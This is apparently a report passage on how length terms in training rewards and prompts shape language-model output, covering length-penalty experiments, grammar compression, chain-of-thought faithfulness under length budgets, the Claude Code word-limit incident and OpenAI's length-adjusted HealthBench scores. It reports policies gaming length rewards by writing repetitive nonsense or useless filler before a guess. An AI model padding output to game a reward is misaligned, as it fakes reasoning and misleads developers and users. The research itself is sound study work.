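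The problem had not shown up in the reward, so the developers also check each weekly version before deploying it. They look at the average length, the share of rewrites that hit the cap and two measures of the model's output probabilities. Over five months, these checks stopped 3 of 20 new versions.

### Length targets and useless filler

A policy can also reach a target length without using the extra text. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, ran into this problem at Netflix when they tried to make reasoning longer. Their models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a user's query broke the company's sensitivity guidelines or whether a title suited a request, with human labels as the right answers.

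In one experiment, GRPO training rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only for correct answers. On the sensitivity task, the model's reasoning shrank from about 300 tokens to 170, and its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, fell from 0.805 to 0.749. Before this training, the model had scored 0.748 without reasoning, so the training had erased the benefit of reasoning.

Dong and colleagues then tried three length terms. The table gives macro-F1 and approximate length in tokens.

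| Reward | Sensitivity | Title quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.805, 300 | 0.539, 280 |
| Correctness only | 0.749, 170 | 0.519, 150 |
| Plus a bonus for every token | 0.210, 8,192 | 0.185, 8,192 |
| Plus a penalty below 1,000 tokens | 0.760, 990 | 0.525, 950 |
| Plus a bonus below 1,000 tokens, if correct | 0.851, 980 | 0.572, 960 |

When the reward included a bonus for every token, the policy wrote repetitive nonsense until it reached the output limit. When the reward instead penalised answers shorter than 1,000 tokens, the policy wrote coherent text of nearly that length, but the researchers describe the text as useless filler before a guess. The penalty was the same for right and wrong answers, so the policy could avoid it without reasoning better.

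The third version gave the bonus only to correct answers shorter than 1,000 tokens:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.0002\,L & \text{if correct and } L < 1000 \\ 1 & \text{if correct and } L \ge 1000 \\ 0 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer of 999 tokens gets a reward of almost 1.2 and one of 1,000 tokens gets 1, which explains why lengths settled just below the target. Macro-F1 rose above its starting value on both tasks by much more than the variation between runs.

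Gating does not fully remove the incentive to pad, because a correct answer with filler gets the same bonus as one with useful reasoning. The higher scores suggest that the reasoning helped, but Dong and colleagues leave to future work whether it reflects how the model reaches its answers. Deleting parts of the reasoning and checking whether the answers change would test this more directly.

The exact form of L1 carries the same risk, which is why *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* recommends penalising only the excess over a target. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) rewarded Qwen3 models for longer reasoning and found that later growth in length tended to come with more repeated loops. With a reward for shorter reasoning, Qwen3-4B's reasoning first became shorter with no loss of correctness, but later grew again, mainly because wrong answers got longer. Developers who stop measuring after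 the early reduction would miss the later growth.

### Are recent models harder to read?

A length budget might also lead a model to keep the content of an answer but pack it into sentences that are harder to follow. Readers already complain about dense prose from AI models. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* discusses "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed English of Claude Code and other coding agents, but doesn't establish its cause.

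Clark, Martin and Mahowald (*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, 2026) measured whether recent models overuse features that psychological research has linked to difficult reading. They collected 120 conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models. Nine of the models were at or near the frontier, including four Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6, and the other five were small open models.

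The features included:

- nouns turned into verbs, as in "calendar it"
- inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "this asymmetry bites"
- stacks of three or more nouns
- object relative clauses without "that", as in "the book the professor wrote"
- long distances between grammatically linked words
- pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a large reference collection

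All nine larger models used rare word sequences and these inanimate subjects more often than human writers. In conversation, most also put linked words further apart and used more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that".

However, the human texts are not close matches. The conversations were compared with film and television subtitles, which imitate speech and have simpler sentences than written advice. For rare word sequences and inanimate subjects, the only human texts compared were highly rated essays by American school students. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the writers' age or the genre.

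Clark and colleagues also compared the models' sentences with paraphrases, which they made by translating each sentence into Japanese and back with a translation model. This should change the wording but keep the meaning, so if a feature is rarer in the paraphrases, the model had probably used it where a more ordinary wording was available. Rare word sequences, nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that" mostly became rarer. Relative clauses with "that" became more common, so the models had tended to leave out the optional word.

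Machine translation shifts any text towards common phrasing and would probably shift human writing in the same direction. But text from the small Llama models and the base Olmo model changed much less, so the translator is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Among the Olmo models, the change in rare word sequences was smallest for the base model, larger for the instruction-tuned model and largest for the reasoning model.

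The Olmo pattern suggests that something in later training makes language denser. Clark and colleagues hypothesise that training on mathematics, code and reasoning rewards correct answers rather than clear ones, while limited context favours compact wording. Their corpus does not separate the effect of a length budget from the effects of other changes in such training. They ran the models in the same software instead of each company's own product, so the word limits in Claude Code's instructions cannot directly explain the results. Newer models are not always denser. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

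### A length penalty and the choice of grammar

To test whether a length penalty can change grammar, Clark and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. One description contains the event "mail", the agent "he", the recipient "the kids" and the object "a book". Both "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are correct, but the first is one token shorter. The reward was

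$$R = c\,f - \lambda L$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct sentence, $f$ is 1 for the right format, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. A sentence had to include every phrase from the description exactly as written and add nothing else. The policy therefore could not save tokens by dropping content, only by choosing a shorter construction.

Training covered four choices of this kind. Three had a variant that was one token shorter: the order of recipient and object, and whether to include "that" in "the book (that) the professor wrote" and in "knew (that) the answer was wrong". The fourth, "picked up the book" or "picked the book up", was a control whose variants were the same length. The researchers trained 24 models, using three random seeds for each combination of length penalty (0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1) and KL penalty (with or without). They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation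 so that it would not magnify one-token differences.

Without a KL penalty, every length penalty made the policy almost always choose the shorter variant. For the two constructions with an optional "that", the policy left the word out more than 98% of the time, even at the smallest length penalty. People vary more; for example, they are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

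In the runs with neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty, the final preference for the shorter variant was anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. So training without a KL penalty could remove the variety by itself, and the length penalty determined which variant remained.

With a KL penalty, the shift was more gradual. Clark and colleagues derive its ideal size for two correct sentences that differ by $\Delta$ tokens:

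$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{short})}{\pi^*(\text{long})} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{short})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{long})} + \frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta}$$

This is the length factor from the earlier formula for a biased scorer, with the sign reversed. The experiment used $\beta = 0.04$. If the starting model chooses each variant half the time and they differ by one token, the best policy chooses the shorter one 56% of the time at $\lambda = 0.01$, 68% at 0.03 and 92% at 0.1. A KL penalty can therefore preserve some natural variation, but a strong enough length penalty removes most of it. Without a KL penalty, the policy keeps shifting toward the shorter variant for as long as training continues.

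The researchers then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the short and long versions of six constructions that the training had not targeted. Two of them, "sure (that)" and "so (that)", also had an optional "that", and the preference for leaving it out carried over consistently. Of the other four, only the possessive shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only without a KL penalty.

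The model's choice between active and passive sentences did not shift, nor did its choice between "to" and "in order to". It already preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies" almost every time, so that test had little room to show a change. Using the active voice or "to" usually saves two tokens, while the possessive saves one, so a general preference for compact language should have affected the first two choices at least as much as the possessive. The policy seems to have learned mainly to drop "that", and the evidence for a broader habit is weaker.

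This experiment is only weak evidence about the prose of commercial models. A commercial model under a length penalty can cut greetings, repetition and unnecessary detail before it needs to change its grammar, whereas in the toy task the model could shorten its text only by changing the grammar. The shorter sentences in the experiment are also ordinary English. Training included only one of the features from the corpus, the relative clause without "that", so there is no direct evidence that a penalty produces stacked nouns or odd verbs. Neither part of the study measured how well people understood the text.

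The explanation also requires that something in commercial training favours brevity. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback has tended to reward longer answers, so they consider checkable rewards a more likely source of this pressure. But checkable rewards often lengthen reasoning when they have no length term. Commercial developers may use length penalties, but the researchers could not observe that training and describe their experiment as a proof of concept. It shows that a length penalty can narrow a model's grammar even when every answer remains correct.

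### Whether shortened reasoning stays honest

A model's written reasoning lets people check why it gave an answer, and a length budget might remove the parts they need. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three reasoning models with a hard length cap, with length targets in the prompt and with a length penalty relative to the group. They counted reasoning as faithful if it helped other models predict the trained model's answers to related questions.

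Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings. In most of those 11, more than half of the loss came from the model answering the same question less consistently, which no explanation could make up for. Some policies had reasoning that was 29% to 65% shorter with no loss of faithfulness.

The researchers also tested whether the shortened reasoning still showed when something in the prompt, such as the user's opinions or a misleading hint, had influenced the answer. It mostly did, with the clearest exception being the tightest budget on medical questions with misleading hints. How much less the reasoning revealed depended more on how far training had shortened it than on its final length, so a model with fairly long reasoning could still reveal less than one with shorter reasoning.

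## Evidence from commercial models and products

The experiments described so far compared training runs that differed in known ways. Outsiders can measure a commercial model's answers and read what its developer publishes, but they can't retrain it with a different reward. Evidence from products is therefore better for showing that answer length changed than for showing why.

### The word limit in Claude Code

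The best-documented case is a failed attempt to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, less wordy, which Anthropic describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On April 16, 2026, the company released Claude Opus 4.7 and added length limits to Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions a product gives a model before the user's first message. The model was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" (a tool call is a request for an action such as running a command or opening a file) and to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer "unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic considered Opus 4.7 "quite verbose" compared with its predecessor, but also believed the verbosity made the model smarter on hard problems.

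Anthropic had tested the limits for several weeks and seen no decline on the evaluations it ran. Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March for other reasons. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4 and reversed the change on April 7. From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour.

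While investigating these complaints, Anthropic removed individual lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to measure each line's effect. One unnamed evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the length limits on April 20. It concluded that they had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

Claude Code's length limits were in the prompt and left the models' weights unchanged, so the incident doesn't show what a length budget in the reward does during training. A policy trained under a budget can learn to write complete short solutions, as L1 did, whereas Claude Code's models received a new instruction without further training. Anthropic doesn't report how much shorter the answers became or which of the two limits caused the problem.

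The incident shows that asking a strong model to be brief can lower the quality of its work, and that several weeks of testing can miss the loss if the set of tasks is too narrow. The evidence for the cause is fairly good because Anthropic could remove a line and test the same model again.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also reports a Reddit user's claim that brevity instructions stayed in the prompt after April 20. The user saw better results with a script that countered five supposed failures at once, so the improvement doesn't show how much the brevity instructions mattered.

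### Measured answer length in OpenAI's models

OpenAI has published average answer lengths for several releases. In its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that length can raise scores without making answers safer or more usable. It therefore began correcting its HealthBench scores for length.

To estimate the correction, OpenAI ran several models at different verbosity settings and measured how the score changed with length. The correction leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged. On the main benchmark, it subtracts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above that length and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The rate is 3.92 points on a harder subset, but only 0.20 on the HealthBench Consensus subset, where all the models score about 95.

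The table combines the results for OpenAI's reasoning models, from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, with those for its faster Instant models.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
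| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2,145 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |

GPT-5.1's answers were 45% longer than GPT-5's, but GPT-5.2's were 37% shorter than GPT-5.1's, so length did not rise steadily from one release to the next. GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score in the table but the lowest adjusted score of the five reasoning models. At OpenAI's rate, its 1,318 extra characters should have added almost 8 points to GPT-5's raw score, but the score rose by only 1.1. Either GPT-5.1's answers were worse in other ways, or extra text adds less to the score once an answer is long. In the second case, a straight-line correction penalises GPT-5.1 too heavily.

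Like length-controlled win rates, the length correction can remove credit for useful detail. Even so, GPT-5.5 Instant wrote longer answers than GPT-5.3 Instant and had a higher adjusted score, so its longer answers were probably somewhat better too.

Answers can also contain more claims without getting much longer. GPT-5.5's answers on HealthBench were only 2% longer than GPT-5.4's. In a separate test, on ChatGPT conversations where users had reported factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI says the second improvement is smaller because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

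The trend towards shorter answers appears to have continued with GPT-5.6 Sol. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists its answers at 1,751 characters on the harder subset, compared with 2,289 for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's table. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower raw score than GPT-5.5 (31.1 against 33.8) but a higher adjusted score (33.1 against 31.5). The website attributes its figures to OpenAI's preview system card, and they fit OpenAI's formula.

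All these lengths come from health questions, so they may not describe how the models answer requests for code or an essay.

### What Anthropic reports about Claude's answers

Anthropic mostly describes changes in length without giving figures. It called Claude Sonnet 4.5 more concise than earlier models. Its *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model's default answers and the documents it writes to disk are longer than those of earlier Opus models.

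On the day of release, Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) described the model as less verbose by default than Opus 4.6, while Anthropic's later account of the Claude Code incident called it quite verbose. These descriptions can both be true because, according to Anthropic's migration guide, Opus 4.7 usually gives shorter answers to simple questions and much longer ones to open-ended requests. It also thinks more at higher effort levels, so its total output can grow even if its visible answers do not.

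Opus 4.7 introduced a new tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, and the same text can now count as up to 35% more tokens than before. A higher token count therefore doesn't necessarily mean a longer answer, so comparisons between versions need to use characters or words.

Opus 5's HealthBench scores suggest that its answers are longer than GPT-5.5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports a HealthBench score of 67.1% before length adjustment and 57.8% after it. Anthropic used OpenAI's method, and at OpenAI's rate the 9.3-point difference implies an average answer of about 3,600 characters, compared with 2,313 for GPT-5.5. On HealthBench Professional, a set of conversations written by physicians, the adjustment lowers Opus 5's score from 73.4% to 59.8%. If Anthropic used OpenAI's rate for this benchmark, 1.47 points per 500 characters, Opus 5's answers averaged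 about 6,600 characters, compared with about 3,800 for GPT-5.5.

These estimates describe Opus 5 at its maximum effort setting. They support the impression that it writes long answers, but they don't show how much longer its answers are than those of the previous Claude model.

### Length control in training and in settings

Some developers of models with downloadable weights have published the length terms in their rewards, including NVIDIA for GRLC and Moonshot AI for Kimi k1.5. In its account of the Claude Code incident, Anthropic confirmed that it used model training, prompting and product changes to reduce verbosity when preparing Claude Code for Opus 4.7. It didn't say whether the training involved a length penalty, a different scorer or examples of concise answers.

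Model developers also let customers adjust the length of answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025) announced a verbosity setting with three levels: low, medium (the default) and high. A separate setting controls reasoning effort. Explicit instructions override the verbosity setting, so a request for a five-paragraph essay should produce five paragraphs at any level, though the level may affect how long each paragraph is.

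OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* reports output token counts for GPT-5 mini at low, medium and high verbosity. A poem used 560, 849 and 1,288 tokens, and a program that sorts a million random numbers used 575, 943 and 2,381. At high verbosity, the program gained command-line options and a second sorting method that the prompt hadn't asked for. Each count comes from a single run, and it probably includes hidden reasoning, because the program written at low verbosity has fewer than 20 lines.

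According to OpenAI's help page, the verbosity setting is not a hard limit. Developers can set a maximum number of output tokens, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* recommends putting clear length limits in the prompt. A user reports in the forum thread *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API* that the low setting had no effect on GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. A reply suggests that the setting reaches the model as a line of prompt text asking for a verbosity of 1, 2 or 5 out of 10. OpenAI has not confirmed this in the thread's visible posts. If it is right, the setting works like the length targets in L1's prompts, and its effect depends on how well the model was trained to follow it.

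Claude's effort setting mainly controls reasoning. Anthropic warns that lowering it doesn't reliably shorten Opus 5's visible answers, and recommends a short instruction to be concise instead. That advice is consistent with the Claude Code incident, because a limit of 25 words between tool calls leaves much less room to fit the length to the task than a general request for focused answers does.

Visible length can also change without any change in what the model writes. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that the model's short notes between tool calls now arrive as thinking blocks, whose text is empty by default. An application that used to show these notes will stop showing them until its developer changes a display setting. Someone who compared only the visible text could wrongly conclude that the model had become more concise.

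### Complaints about wordy and dense answers

Users complain that answers are too long or too compressed, sometimes about the same model. The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) collects Reddit posts about Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT from one week in August. One user says that half or more of a response can be "poetry", with only one point in six relevant to the question. Another says the newest Claude models use so much technical slang that the user sometimes has to look up a word. A third describes repeatedly asking for the same summary in simpler language.

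These posts are weak evidence about how common the problems are. The site is anonymous and critical of AI, it chose the quotations, and it extended its search to a week because two days produced too little. It also quotes users who disagree.

The companies' own guides partly support the complaints. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 writes longer answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as tending towards "detailed, formatted responses", and offers prompts to discourage jargon, stock phrases and invented compound labels such as "exact-head checks". The corpus study by Clark and colleagues also found several features of difficult prose in recent models' writing.

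This evidence does not identify a cause. A scorer that favours length could make answers wordy and a length penalty could make them dense, but fine-tuning examples or instructions in a product's prompt could have either effect. Users can be right that a product has become worse without knowing why. In March 2026 they correctly noticed a decline in Claude Code that Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce. The word limit cannot have caused those early complaints because Anthropic had not yet introduced it.

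### What would connect a product's length to its reward

To attribute a change in output length to the reward, outsiders would need to know how the reward is defined, including the scorer, the weight of any length term, whether that term counts reasoning as well as the visible answer, and whether it applies to poor answers. They would also need to know how the optimiser averages the loss, since that can lengthen answers even when the reward ignores length.

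They would then need average lengths throughout training, on a fixed set of prompts, with reasoning and visible text measured separately. If GPT-5.1's answers were already long before reinforcement learning began, the reward did not cause most of the increase over GPT-5. If they grew during reinforcement learning, the reward would be a more likely cause, but the training prompts or the optimiser could still explain the growth. A second run from the same starting model, with only the length term or the scorer changed, would distinguish between these explanations, as in Li and colleagues' chat experiment.

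Logs from a finished product cannot replace that comparison. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found, according to InfoQ, that reasoning had become measurably shallower and that the agent had begun to edit files before researching them. Her data could show that the agent's behaviour had changed, but Anthropic needed access to its own settings, code and prompts to trace the users' complaints to three product changes, none of which altered the model's weights.
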